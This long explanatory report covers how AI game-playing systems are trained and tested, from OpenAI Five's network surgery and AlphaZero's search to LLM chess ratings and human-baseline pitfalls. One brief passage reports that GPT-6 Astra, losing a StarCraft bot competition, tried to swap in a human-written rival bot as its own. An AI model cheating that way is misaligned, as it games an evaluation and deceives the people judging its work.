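The AlphaStar rows use Brockman's Dota 2 figure as a stand-in for StarCraft II, so they give only an order of magnitude. They also leave out the practice of the people AlphaStar imitated. At about ten minutes a game, the 971,000 recordings alone hold more than 18 years of play, by people who had already learned the game. Each network also trained against the rest of the league, so its own hours understate the training needed to produce it.

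### What happened when the game changed

In 2018, Valve updated Dota 2 about once every two weeks. Some updates changed the map, the items or what the heroes could do, and OpenAI also kept changing the network and the information it received. Retraining from scratch after each change would have been far too slow, so the team developed methods, which it called surgery, for transferring a trained network to the new conditions.

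The simplest case is new information. Suppose one layer of the network multiplies its inputs x by a table of weights W, and OpenAI wants to add a timer that shows when the next soldiers will appear. It gives the new input a weight of zero:

new output = W × x + 0 × timer = old output

The timer's weight starts at zero, so on the first day the network plays exactly as before. If the timer is useful, training changes that weight.

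When the game itself changed, the old network usually played the new version well enough to continue learning from there, but OpenAI preferred to phase in new features by gradually increasing the share of training games that included them from zero to 100%. It learned to do this from its experience with "buyback", which lets a player pay to bring a dead hero back immediately. A script had originally decided when to use buyback. When OpenAI gave the network full control of that decision all at once, the network used buyback badly and began adapting the rest of its strategy to games in which every player used it badly.

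OpenAI performed more than twenty of these surgeries in ten months. The last big one let the team switch to a newly released version of the game eight days before the match with OG. To measure how much time surgery had saved, the researchers trained a second network, Rerun, from random weights on the final version only, and it reached the same level in two months. Twenty fresh starts at two months each would have taken 40 months instead of 10, though Berner and colleagues call this comparison naive because in practice they would have restarted less often.

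Rerun also showed that once the game and the system had settled, training from scratch took less computation than surgery and produced a stronger player. It used about 150 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a thousand trillion calculations a second), against 770 for OpenAI Five, and beat the original in more than 98% of games. Surgery was still worthwhile while the game and the system kept changing. Even Rerun probably needed thousands of years of play, if its play shrank in proportion to its computation.

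Surgery reduced the amount of retraining needed but did not eliminate it. When an update changed the abilities of one hero, Lich, OpenAI dropped him from the pool. OpenAI also spent several weeks training the network on as many as 25 heroes. With the added heroes, the network reached about the 95th percentile of players, but it was not improving fast enough to be ready for OG. A network that had already played tens of thousands of years of Dota 2 still needed a lot of practice to play a new hero well.

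AlphaStar provides less evidence on this point. Blizzard, the publisher of StarCraft II, changed the set of maps a few weeks before the Battle.net test. DeepMind did not retrain AlphaStar or try it on the new maps. AlphaStar already knew four of the seven maps and played only on those, which the rules allowed because human players may also limit themselves to four.

### General-purpose models by December 2026

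No general-purpose model appears to have beaten professionals at Dota 2, StarCraft II or League of Legends, a close relative of Dota 2, by early December 2026. Ngo (2025) reported in *Elon Musk challenges top League of Legends team to face AI Grok* that Musk wanted Grok 5, a model from his company xAI, to play the best human League of Legends team in 2026. According to PCGamesN's *Elon Musk wants Grok AI to challenge League of Legends' best esports*, Musk said the model was designed to play any game by reading the instructions and experimenting, and the champions, T1, replied to him. The match does not seem to have taken place, so the challenge doesn't show whether a general-purpose model could win.

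Luo and colleagues list OpenAI Five and AlphaStar alongside programs for the team game Honor of Kings and the racing game Gran Turismo, and those programs are specialized too. Language models have the further disadvantage of replying slowly, whereas OpenAI Five made more than seven decisions a second in Dota 2.

A model can get around slow replies by writing a program beforehand to play for it. *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (Kotzer, 2026) describes something like this on October 2, 2026, when bots written by AI models competed against bots written by people in StarCraft: Brood War, the predecessor of StarCraft II. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was doing badly and tried to replace its own bot with a human-written rival, as *GPT-6 Astra Tried to Replace Its StarCraft Bot With a Human-Written Rival* (Kicevski, 2026) also reports.

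No professionals took part, and human-written bots are much easier to beat. When Vinyals and colleagues reviewed the field in 2019, no StarCraft bot had beaten even strong casual players, although the best bots could see the whole map and take tens of thousands of actions a minute.

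## Board games: training for a game, being given its rules, or having read about it

OpenAI Five and AlphaStar chose each action without first simulating it. In a board game, a player can do better because the rules are short and exact. A program that applies them, called a forward model, returns the exact result of any move, so a player can use it to search thousands of possible continuations before choosing a move.

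Search gives teams new ways to prepare a program for a game. A team can still train a network on the game, as DeepMind did with AlphaZero. It can also give the rules to a general search program just before play, or ask a language model that has read about the game to pick a move.

### AlphaZero's network and search

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go with one algorithm. Given a position, its network outputs a probability p for each move, which reflects how promising the move looks, and a number v that estimates the result of the game, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

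Before each move, AlphaZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which consists of many short simulations. Each one starts at the current position and follows a line of moves until it reaches a position the search has not yet evaluated. The network estimates v for that position, and the program adds the estimate to the running average of every move that led there. At each step along the way, the simulation follows the move with the highest score:

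average value + c × p × √(visits to the position) ÷ (1 + visits to the move)

Visits are the simulations that have passed through a position or move so far, and the constant c sets how much the search explores. Suppose c is 1 and a position has had 100 visits. Move A has a probability of 0.6, 80 visits and an average value of 0.10, so its score is 0.10 + 0.6 × 10 ÷ 81, or about 0.17. Move B has a probability of 0.1, 5 visits and an average value of 0.20, so its score is 0.20 + 0.1 × 10 ÷ 6, or about 0.37. The next simulation tries B because its score is higher. If the opponent has a strong reply, B's average falls and the search returns to A. In matches, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits.

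During training the program plays against itself, with 800 simulations per move. The share of visits each move receives, π, is usually a better guide than the network's first impression p, because it includes the look-ahead. Once the game ends with result z, the program adjusts the network's weights to reduce

loss = (z − v)² − (sum over moves of π × log p) + a small penalty on large weights

The first term pulls the estimate v towards the actual result, and the second pulls the move probabilities towards each move's share of the search's visits. If the network gave B 10% and the search gave it 60% of the visits, training raises B's probability towards 60%. The next search then starts from better estimates and produces better targets.

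Silver and colleagues trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game, starting from random weights. The chess network played 44 million games in 9 hours, the shogi network 24 million in 12 hours and the Go network 21 million in 34 hours, with 5,000 specialized chips generating the games. In matches of 100 games, AlphaZero beat the chess engine Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and the shogi engine Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. Some chess programmers objected that the fixed minute per move and the small memory put Stockfish at a disadvantage. In Go, AlphaZero won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program, that had trained for three days. In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, against Stockfish's 70 million, so its network must have been very good at directing the search to the moves that mattered.

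All three games used the same settings, except for one noise level that depended on the typical number of legal moves, but the trained networks were not interchangeable. The chess network's output is a table of 4,672 possible moves on an 8 by 8 board. Shogi needs a table of 11,259 moves on a 9 by 9 board, including drops, which return captured pieces to play. The chess network has no output for a drop.

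AlphaZero also had perfect knowledge of the rules. Its search used them to work out the position after each move and to score finished games, and the program set the probability of every illegal move to zero. It therefore didn't need any of its 44 million training games to learn how chess pieces move. MuZero, a later program, searched without being given the rules by learning its own model of the game.

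### Programs that receive the rules just before play

In general game playing, a field that Stanford researchers started in the 2000s, the programmers do not know which games their program will face. The program receives the rules at the start of a match, in a formal notation called the Game Description Language. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, explain how the language works. A description consists of facts and of rules for deriving new facts. For Tidewalk, the invented game in which land and water swap places after every third move, half of the swap might look like this:

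```
(<= (next (square ?x ?y land))
    (true (square ?x ?y water))
    (true (moves_since_swap 2)))
```

The arrow means "if". A square will be land after the next move if it is water now and two moves have passed since the last swap. A name that begins with a question mark can stand for anything, so this rule covers all 36 squares. Other rules, with keywords such as "legal", list the moves a player may make. Any fact that no rule derives is false in the next state, so the description also needs rules that keep land as land and water as water between swaps. Without them, the board would disappear after one move.

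An interpreter for the language turns the description into a forward model, which the player uses to search. A common method is a simpler version of AlphaZero's search, without the network. The program plays random moves from each new position to the end of the game and uses the average result to estimate the position's value. CadiaPlayer, a program from Reykjavik University, won the field's annual competition in 2007 with this approach. It could begin a game within minutes of first receiving the rules.

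Search needs a forward model because it has to compare alternatives, and moves in a real game can't be undone. To learn whether a move loses, the program must try it, see what follows, then go back and try another. If a tester gave such a program only Tidewalk's screen and arrow keys, it would be unable to search.

Game-playing programs are weaker without training. Random games are a poor guide to the value of a chess position, because one precise reply may refute a move that looks good against most others. Silver and colleagues note that chess programs using traditional Monte Carlo tree search were much weaker than conventional engines with hand-built evaluation. General game players still show that competent play does not always need training on the game, but they need a person to write down the rules completely and without error.

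### Code world models: a language model writes the simulator

Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) used a language model for that job in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, a Google DeepMind paper that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Their system first plays five games with random moves and records them. Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro then receives the records and the rules in ordinary English, and writes a Python program that lists the legal moves, applies a move, and determines when the game is over and who won.

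The model's first attempt at the code often contains mistakes, so the system uses every recorded move to test whether the program, given the position and the move, produces the position that followed. It sends failures back to the model, which revises the code until every test passes or the system has used 500 requests. On average, tic-tac-toe and Connect Four took 2 requests, and a new chess variant took about 5. During play, a standard Monte Carlo tree search runs 1,000 simulations on the finished program before each move. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such a search needs no further training if the code is right.

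In games with hidden cards, the search has to start from a complete position, including the cards the player cannot see, so the model also writes a function that guesses a history consistent with what the player has seen.

The main opponent was Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its moves directly, with the same rules and the same five recorded games. Both players used the same language model, but the code-writing system also used the simulator it had written and search. They played each game 200 times, with each side moving first in 100. The table shows the code-writing system's results in the seven games that end in a win, a draw or a loss.

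| Game | Wins–draws–losses | Wins because Gemini forfeited |
|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | 200–0–0 | 200 |
| Connect Four | 200–0–0 | 3 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 5–195–0 | 0 |
| Generalized tic-tac-toe (new) | 182–1–17 | 0 |
| Generalized chess (new) | 200–0–0 | 189 |
| Quadranto (new, hidden information) | 166–8–26 | 16 |
| Hand of war (new, hidden information) | 68–14–118 | 16 |

The other three games (bargaining, Leduc poker and gin rummy) produce payoffs instead of simple wins. Lehrach and colleagues report that their system beat or matched Gemini in nine of the ten games.

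A player forfeited if it failed to give a legal move, and the arena did not tell players which moves were legal. The backgammon result and almost all of the generalized chess result therefore show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not produce legal moves reliably, not how well either side played. The same is true of gin rummy, where Gemini forfeited at least 99% of the games. The good evidence that its opponent played better comes from Connect Four, generalized tic-tac-toe and Quadranto, where Gemini mostly made legal moves and still lost.

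The code-writing system lost more often than it won in Hand of war, and 50 of its 118 losses were forfeits. The model never produced a correct simulator for gin rummy, which has a complicated scoring phase. After all 500 requests, the best code got about three quarters of test moves right.

Lehrach and colleagues count a game as new if no source code for it exists on the internet, but two of their four new games are variants of chess and tic-tac-toe. Training on existing chess programs makes it much easier for a model to write a program for a chess variant.

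The written simulator can also replace the real game for training. The team trained a small network by reinforcement learning on 10 million moves inside each simulator. These networks mostly lost to the search in the fully visible games. In Connect Four, the network won 92 of 100 games against Gemini when moving first and 2 of 100 when moving second.

### When the simulator passes every test and still loses

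The team also played its system against the same search running on the games' true code. The two were about even in most of the five fully visible games. The paper's text says they were about even in all five, but its detailed results show that the code-writing system lost 185 of 200 backgammon games, even though its simulator had reproduced 99.93% of test moves correctly. The paper doesn't explain the gap.

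*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) shows that a simulator with very few errors can still lead to losses if those errors involve a rule that often decides games. Aguilar Martín added a tie-break rule to a small board game. The rule decided only 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players. A simulator without the rule could pass every test on recorded random games, and it was more than 98% accurate on the positions visited by the search that used it. That search still won only 40.4% of games, compared with 49.5% when it used the correct simulator.

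His formula for the expected harm is

harm = cost of the missing rule × (1 − r)ᴺ

where r is the chance that one random game triggers the rule and N is the number of random games in the test. With r at 2.5%, five recorded games, the number Lehrach and colleagues used, would miss the rule 88% of the time (0.975⁵). A hundred games would miss it 8% of the time.

More examples did not help the language models in his experiments, two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They wrote correct code for rules that the description stated, but they didn't work out the missing rule from recorded moves, even when he picked examples that showed it in action. Code world models of this kind thus depend heavily on the instructions in the prompt. (Systems that have to model an unknown video game from play alone face the harder version of this problem.)

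### Chess learned from text

Language models can also play without a simulator, by continuing a written record of the game. In September 2023 OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a completion model, which continues whatever text it receives. When people gave it the moves of a chess game in standard notation, it continued with good ones. Carlini (2023) observed in *Playing chess with large language models* that, until that week, a learned model that was good at chess had to be designed to play games.

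Estimates of its strength ranged from about 1700 to 2000 on the Elo scale, the level of a good club player. A player rated 200 Elo points above an opponent should score about 76% against them, and one rated 400 points above should score about 91%. OpenAI's chat models, including the larger GPT-4, did far worse and made many illegal moves. Some of this weakness came from how people prompted them. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* put ChatGPT at around 1000 with the right prompt, at a time when popular videos showed it inventing moves.

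In November 2024, the blogger Dynomight found that most other language models were still terrible at chess. Dynomight then tried to improve GPT-4o's play by varying the wording of the prompt, adding a few worked examples, fine-tuning the model on chess games (a short round of further training), and having it repeat the whole game before giving its next move. According to Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, Dynomight's theory was that models play much worse when a game record is recast as a conversation. Willison adds that GPT-4o came close to the older completion model with enough work on the prompt. GPT-3.5 Turbo also learned chess much better when it was fine-tuned on games written as one block of notation than on games split into alternating messages.

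These tests show that a model can have an ability at a game that an ordinary prompt fails to bring out, but they don't show that the ability came without preparation. OpenAI researchers disclosed in December 2023 that GPT-4's training data included chess games by players rated above 1800, and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct may well have had similar data. Adjusting a model's weights on recorded chess games is task-specific training in the strict sense, even though nobody was trying to build a chess program and the model played no games during training.

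### How strong the models are in November 2026

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, have since overtaken the 2023 model. The latest figures come from a copy of chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* dated November 15, 2026, which rates models by their games against each other and against chess programs of known strength. The word after each model's name shows how much reasoning the testers allowed it.

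| Model | Released | Rating | 95% range | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | Nov 2026 | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, medium | Feb 2026 | 2037 | 1923–2152 | 60 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | Sept 2026 | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high | Nov 2026 | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Sept 2023 | 1643 | 1545–1741 | 118 |
| GPT-5.5, high | Apr 2026 | 378 | 258–498 | 38 |

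The site converts the top rating to roughly 2130 on the scale of the international chess federation, FIDE, which is the level of a strong club player. Chess engines are much stronger. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports a rating of 3652 for Stockfish in April 2026, though on a different scale.

Progress has been quick but very uneven. None of the 13 models that *ChessArena* (2026) tested beat Maia-1100, a program that imitates amateur players, but the leaders in the table are now rated hundreds of points above it. GPT-5.5, however, is at the level of a program that moves at random, to which the site assigns a rating of 400. Ratings also depend on the test. In April 2026, *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026) listed Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1869 on one ranking and 1511 on another.

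Illegal moves can account for part of a low rating. According to chessbenchllm, a model receives the position, a diagram of the board and all the moves so far. It gets one retry after an illegal move, and a second illegal move loses the game, as under FIDE rules. GPT-5.5's first attempts were legal 97.2% of the time. If its errors were independent and any two in a game meant a loss, it would forfeit about 31% of 40-move games. At GPT-6 Astra's rate of 99.5%, a model would forfeit under 2%.

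None of these numbers show how much chess the developers included in training. The developers may have used recorded games, rewards for winning, both or neither.

Queen, a model that Princeton researchers released in October 2026, is much stronger at 2697, but it reads the board with a network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The researchers rated that network at 2987 by itself. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026) reports that with the network removed, the remaining language model rated 514 and lost all 32 of its games. By the test set out earlier, Queen clearly depends on a component made for one game.

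### Following the rules and playing well

Świechowski and colleagues tested whether four language models could follow rules they had just received, using descriptions of 35 games in the Game Description Language. In one task, the models had to write out the complete position that follows a given move. Gemini 2.5 Pro got the whole position right 95.6% of the time on average, GPT-OSS 120B 80.6% and Llama 3.3 70B 31.3%. Another task, listing every legal move, was harder.

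In chess, Gemini's answers contained nearly all the right facts (an average overlap of 0.998 with the correct list), but only 85% of the positions were completely correct. Small errors add up when a model looks several moves ahead. If errors were independent, a model that is right 95.6% of the time would get ten moves in a row right 64% of the time. Świechowski and colleagues found that accuracy did fall as the number of moves grew. A correct simulator written in code doesn't make these errors, no matter how many moves it simulates.

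Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, tested whether models that can follow a game's rules also play it well. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 each played ten games of Connect Four against random moves and won all of them, so they could follow the rules. Each then played ten games against a Monte Carlo tree search with 5,000 simulations per move and lost all of them, making only about ten moves per game on average. The search had no training on Connect Four either, only its rules and a forward model. Ten games is a small sample, and newer models might do better.

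The same paper checked whether models were merely recalling familiar positions. In one disguised version of tic-tac-toe, players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. This is equivalent to tic-tac-toe because the numbers fit into a three-by-three square in which every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15. A harder version adds 5 to every number, so the winning total is 30.

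Six smaller models played the harder version against a perfect opponent. GPT-5 nano's share of optimal moves fell from 88.0% in ordinary tic-tac-toe to 78.5%, and GPT-OSS's fell from 90.1% to 77.9%. Gemini 3 Flash stayed at 99.5%, and the other three improved. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, one of the three, named tic-tac-toe in only about a quarter of its reasoning summaries but chose an optimal move 99.1% of the time. Recalling the familiar board can't explain that, though a model may recognize a game without naming it.

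In Connect Four, the models mainly lacked search, which they can get by writing code. Aguilar Martín had a language model write a Connect Four simulator and ran a standard search on it. This combination won 29 games to 1 against the same model choosing moves directly.

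## People learning a new game, and what they already know

The human opponents in these comparisons have ranged from a games tester with two hours of practice to Dota 2 professionals with thousands of hours. Even a person who has never seen a particular game knows that keys open doors, things fall and fire hurts, while a network with random weights has none of this knowledge. Researchers can test how much such knowledge helps by making parts of it useless and measuring how much longer people take.

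### A platform game in disguise

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) studied players' prior knowledge using a browser game that resembles Montezuma's Revenge. The player steers a figure along platforms and up ladders, picks up a key and takes it to a door. Touching an angry pink creature, landing on spikes or falling off the bottom restarts the game. The researchers made several altered versions of the game, all with the same shortest route, and recruited 120 people online for each. Each person played only one version and wasn't told the goal.

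| Version | Average minutes | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need alternating left and right presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks replace the pictures of objects and ladders | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Pictures mislead (coins and ice cream for dangers, fire for ladders) | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space is disguised and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
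| Plain blocks for objects, hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All visual clues about objects hidden | 20 | 40 |

Players did worse when the pictures lost their meaning, and worse still when they lost more general clues. With plain blocks, only 42 of 120 people reached the key before the door, whereas nearly everyone did in the original. They could still see that a block was an object and probably worth visiting, but the decoys removed even those clues. Changes to physics and controls hurt players less. When the researchers turned the screen on its side, so that things fell sideways, or reversed the arrow keys, people took about three minutes.

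The 20-minute average is probably too low, because it may well leave out the people who found that version hardest. Many players gave up before finishing, even though the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25.

Prior knowledge can also hurt players' performance. In another small game, 30 players saw a robot and a princess, assumed that the princess was the goal and walked straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random found hidden rewards by chance and collected almost four times as much as the players did.

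### Where the "four million actions" come from

Dubey and colleagues used a smaller platform game to compare people with a reinforcement learner. Forty people finished it in just under a minute, with about 3,000 key inputs. Another forty played it with disguised pictures and took two minutes and 6,500 inputs. Standard reinforcement learners were too slow to finish, because the game gave no reward until the end. The researchers also tested a learner with curiosity-based exploration, which adds a reward for reaching situations the learner predicts badly. It needed about four million inputs for either version, about 1,300 times as many as people needed for the ordinary version and 600 times as many for the disguised one.

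People took between 1.8 and 20 minutes on the larger game, but it was too hard for the learner, so the four million inputs should not be compared with those times.

Most disguises of the small game made no difference to the learner, but it needed nearly twice as many inputs when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike. Dubey and colleagues put this down to the network's design, which applies the same filters to every part of the picture and so assumes that similar shapes mean similar things. Even a network with random weights therefore has a little prior knowledge built in. (The averages cover only runs that succeeded, which flatters the learner.)

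In 2026, Popular Science reported the same number without naming a study, writing that a curiosity-based learner may need four million keyboard interactions, or about 37 hours of play, to finish a game. MIT Technology Review gave both figures in its 2018 report on the experiment by Dubey and colleagues, which is almost certainly their origin. The paper itself does not give the 37 hours, but four million actions would take about that long at 30 actions a second.

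Popular Science then compares the 37 hours with "under 10 hours" for a person to work out new game mechanics, a ratio of about four to one. People in the actual experiment needed less than a minute. The 37-hour figure also comes from one 2017 algorithm playing one small game, so it doesn't show how long a system needs in 2026.

### Learning an Atari game in fifteen minutes

In *Human Learning in Atari*, Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017) had 127 people each play one of four Atari games they had not played before for at least 15 minutes, and told them only which keys they could use. Players beat random button pressing within the first minute. On three of the four games, they reached the level of DeepMind's professional tester within 15 minutes. This comparison somewhat favours the players, because the researchers plotted each person's best score so far, while the tester's figure is an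 average over many games.

The researchers also tested two kinds of help in Frostbite, a game where the player jumps between moving ice floes to build an igloo. People with no help averaged 356 points in their first game. Those who had read the original instruction manual averaged 1,848, and those who had watched an 86-second video of a fairly good player averaged 1,144. Either kind of help improved scores about as much as five minutes of practice. The video could have given people moves to copy, but the manual mostly explained the objects and the goal. Tsividis and colleagues took this as a hint that people build a model of how the game works and use it to plan.

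Instructions can help a language model even more. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on 70 text games with hidden rules and goals. The model won 18 games without the rules and 69 when given a short description of them, which included no strategy.

Blurring the birds and fish in Frostbite had no significant effect on people's scores (417 points, against 356), which seems to conflict with the results from the disguised platform game. But people playing the blurred version could still recognize the water, the ice and the igloo, and knowledge of real birds is little use in a game where birds push the player around. Recognizing the platform game's key and door helps a player much more in working out what to do. The Frostbite averages were also too uncertain to rule out a moderate effect.

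A larger experiment covers 300 people and 90 simple games. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, scored each player with

efficiency = (levels won ÷ levels in the game) × (levels won ÷ steps taken)

Someone who wins all five levels of a game in 1,000 steps gets an efficiency score of 0.005. A network that wins two of the five in 250,000 steps gets 0.0000032, about 1,600 times less. People generally finished these games within 1,000 actions. A later version of the deep Q-network was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 of the 90 games.

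The team also built a program called EMPA, which starts with general ideas about objects, contact and goals. It writes a theory of the game, seeks contacts between objects it has not yet seen touch, and plans by simulating the theory. Its efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games. This is good evidence that the right starting knowledge can account for learning at human speed, but EMPA's knowledge suited the test unusually well. It received a list of objects and their positions instead of a picture, and it wrote its theories in a notation that researchers had designed for games of this kind.

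### What counts as a fair comparison

Many of the numbers in earlier sections are open to the objection that people are trained in advance too, and these experiments support it. The deep Q-network had to learn both to see and to play from Frostbite alone. Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, quote a reviewer who argued that people and the network "may be better seen as solving different tasks". Some advocates of neural networks add that evolution gave the human brain an immense amount of further training.

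Lake and colleagues accept all of this and still think the comparison is worth making. People's earlier training was not on Frostbite and will also help them in the next game, whereas the network's 924 hours of practice are useful only in Frostbite. People can also take on a new goal in a game they know, such as getting the lowest possible score or beating a friend by just a few points. The network would need retraining for each new goal.

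The disagreement is mostly about what the comparison should measure. To compare ways of learning, both sides should start with similar knowledge. If the learner starts from scratch, that means giving it broad training first or taking knowledge away from the people. The disguised small game took away some of that knowledge, and people still needed about 600 times fewer inputs. But they still had their eyesight, their familiarity with arrow keys and the idea that a game has a goal, so this doesn't settle how good the learning method itself is.

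Another approach is to compare people with the network only after it has had time to learn to see. One improved deep Q-network reached 19% of the tester's Frostbite score after 116 hours and 46% after 231, and it seems unlikely that it spent all of the 115 hours in between still learning to see. Two of the paper's authors watched two minutes of expert play and then scored more than 80% of the tester's average after about five minutes.

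If the aim is instead to find out which system copes better with a new game, each should start with whatever it already has, and only play on the new game should count. A network with random weights loses this comparison badly. That result fairly describes the network but not its learning rule, which might do much better from other starting weights. Lake and colleagues doubted in 2016 that larger networks and more data alone would supply such a starting point.

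Language models do not start a new game from nothing, because their training text includes many game manuals and strategy guides. If a fair comparison with people requires equal preparation, language models have read too much and probably have too little experience of moving things around. If each side may use what it already knows, general training on the internet should be as acceptable as a human childhood, as long as the training data did not include the new game or close copies of it.

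If a language model fails to discover the hidden swap in Tidewalk, for example, a lack of earlier training is a poor explanation. If it succeeds as quickly as newcomers do, its general training doesn't disqualify the result, since the newcomers also bring experience of other games. The model and the people should also get the same help during the test. A manual helped beginners at Frostbite, so a model that receives the rules should be compared with people who have read them.

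### How a human baseline can mislead

The usual human baseline for Atari comes from a single professional tester. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, compared that baseline with the world records for 58 games. On the scale where the tester scores 100%, the median record was about 4,400%. Rainbow, one of the best reinforcement learners of the time, looked superhuman on that scale, with a median of about 200%, but the same scores gave a median of only 4.2% when the records counted as 100%.

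Part of that gap exists because some of the records took several hours of play, while testers usually stopped a program after 30 minutes. In easy games such as Enduro, a trained program never dies, so a 30-minute limit gives about six times the score of a 5-minute limit. People also play better when they have more time for each decision. The players in *Atari-HEAD* (2019), who had enough time to think about their moves, matched or beat the world record on eight games.

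In newer tests, the machine often gets the extra thinking time. *AI GAMESTORE* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) gave 106 people a single two-minute try at each of ten games. The language models also got two minutes of game time, but the game paused every second while they chose their actions, and they took 12 to 18 times as long overall. A two-minute try measures how well people play a game when they first meet it. A model could pass that test but fail to learn a new game as fast as a skilled person, or the reverse. Julian Togelius and his colleagues ask for an AI with the second ability, and NYU Tandon puts the time a skilled person needs at "perhaps tens of hours".

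The choice of average also affects how models compare with people. Ying and colleagues refer to the human average in their abstract, but they scored the models against the human median. If five players score 10, 20, 30, 40 and 900, the median is 30 and the mean is 200, so a model with 60 points has twice the median score but less than a third of the mean.

A median can also hide people who fail completely. In *Language and Experience* (2025), the median participant solved 9 of 10 new games, but in one of the games 40% of players solved fewer than two of the four levels. People in *Reason to Play* (2026) solved 75% of the levels they encountered, from 49% on one game to 93% on another. A baseline can leave out such failures. According to *VISTA* (2026), the ARC-AGI-3 baseline covers only people who completed the level in question.

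The opposite problem arises when the best person's result is used to represent everyone. Each of the 70 games in DiG-bench had at least one human winner on a first attempt, so the results chart shows humans at 100%. Battleday and colleagues wanted only to confirm that people could beat the games, not to measure typical skill. They recruited many of the players through academics and puzzle-solving communities, and some players spent more than an hour on a game. If one player in ten can solve a game, the chance that at least one of 30 players solves it is 96% (1 − 0.9³⁰). The best single model won 50 games. Taking the best model for each game gives 57, which is more comparable to the human figure.

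Very small samples have a similar weakness, because one unusual player can shift the result. The human reference for GameWorld, a test with 170 tasks, is two computer science graduate students. Players also vary in effort. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) compares language-model agents with college students on games with unfamiliar rules. Some students did less testing in the later rounds of one game, which may partly explain their lower scores.

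Readers often cannot check for these problems, at least in related fields. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on tests of how well AI models understand images. Forty-nine gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated how much time the people had.

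## Agents trained on many games and tested on others

People bring experience of other games to a new one, while the Atari networks started training on each game from random weights. Researchers have tried to give networks the same advantage by training them on many games and testing them on new ones. As with the team that prepared for Tidewalk on two hundred other grid games, the results depend heavily on how closely the new games resemble the old ones. They also depend on whether the network gets some training on a new game before it is scored.

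### New levels of the same game

The easiest test keeps the same game and changes only the levels. In 2018, Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI trained nine agents on CoinRun, a platform game. Eight of them trained on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and the ninth got a new level every time. Each agent made about two million attempts, so the one with 100 levels played each level about 20,000 times. It solved nearly all of its training levels but only about two thirds of new ones. This gap shrank as the number of training levels grew, but it was still substantial below 4,000 levels and had not quite closed at 16,000. The agent that got a new level every time did best on new levels.

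In 2019, Cobbe and colleagues extended the experiment with Procgen, a set of 16 games with machine-generated levels, again training a separate agent for each game. In some games, agents needed to train on as many as 10,000 levels before they did about as well on new levels as on the ones they had trained on. In many games, once the training set was large enough, adding levels also improved scores on the training levels, perhaps because the easier levels prepared the agent for the harder ones.

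A new level keeps the game's controls, rules and goal, so success on new levels doesn't show that an agent can transfer its skill to another game.

### Single networks that play many games

In 2022, DeepMind trained one network, Gato, on 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, navigating 3D mazes, captioning pictures, holding conversations and stacking blocks with a robot arm. Gato converts the data from all of these tasks into sequences of numbers and learns to predict what comes next, much as a language model does. It learned the games by imitating recordings of specialist agents, each trained on its own game. Its Atari skill therefore depended on task-specific training of both the specialists and Gato.

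DeepMind trained a version of Gato without four of the tasks, then trained it briefly on recordings of each. On one of them, the Atari game Boxing, the earlier training gave Gato no advantage over a network that started from random weights.

Researchers at Google got better results the same year with a network that played only Atari games. They trained it on recordings of deep Q-networks playing 41 games while still learning, which included both bad and good play. The network learned to predict each action and the points that followed it. At test time, the program used it to choose actions typical of high-scoring play. As Luo and colleagues note, this method can select good behaviour that exists in the recordings but cannot make up for a lack of exploration.

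The network averaged about 126% of the human reference score on the 41 games it was trained on. The team also held out five games, including Pong and Space Invaders, and trained the network further on a small share of the recordings from each. It generally did better than networks without the earlier training. Although the five games used the same console and joystick as the other 41, which included many shooters, the network still had to train on each new game.

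### Adaptive Agent: training a network to learn during play

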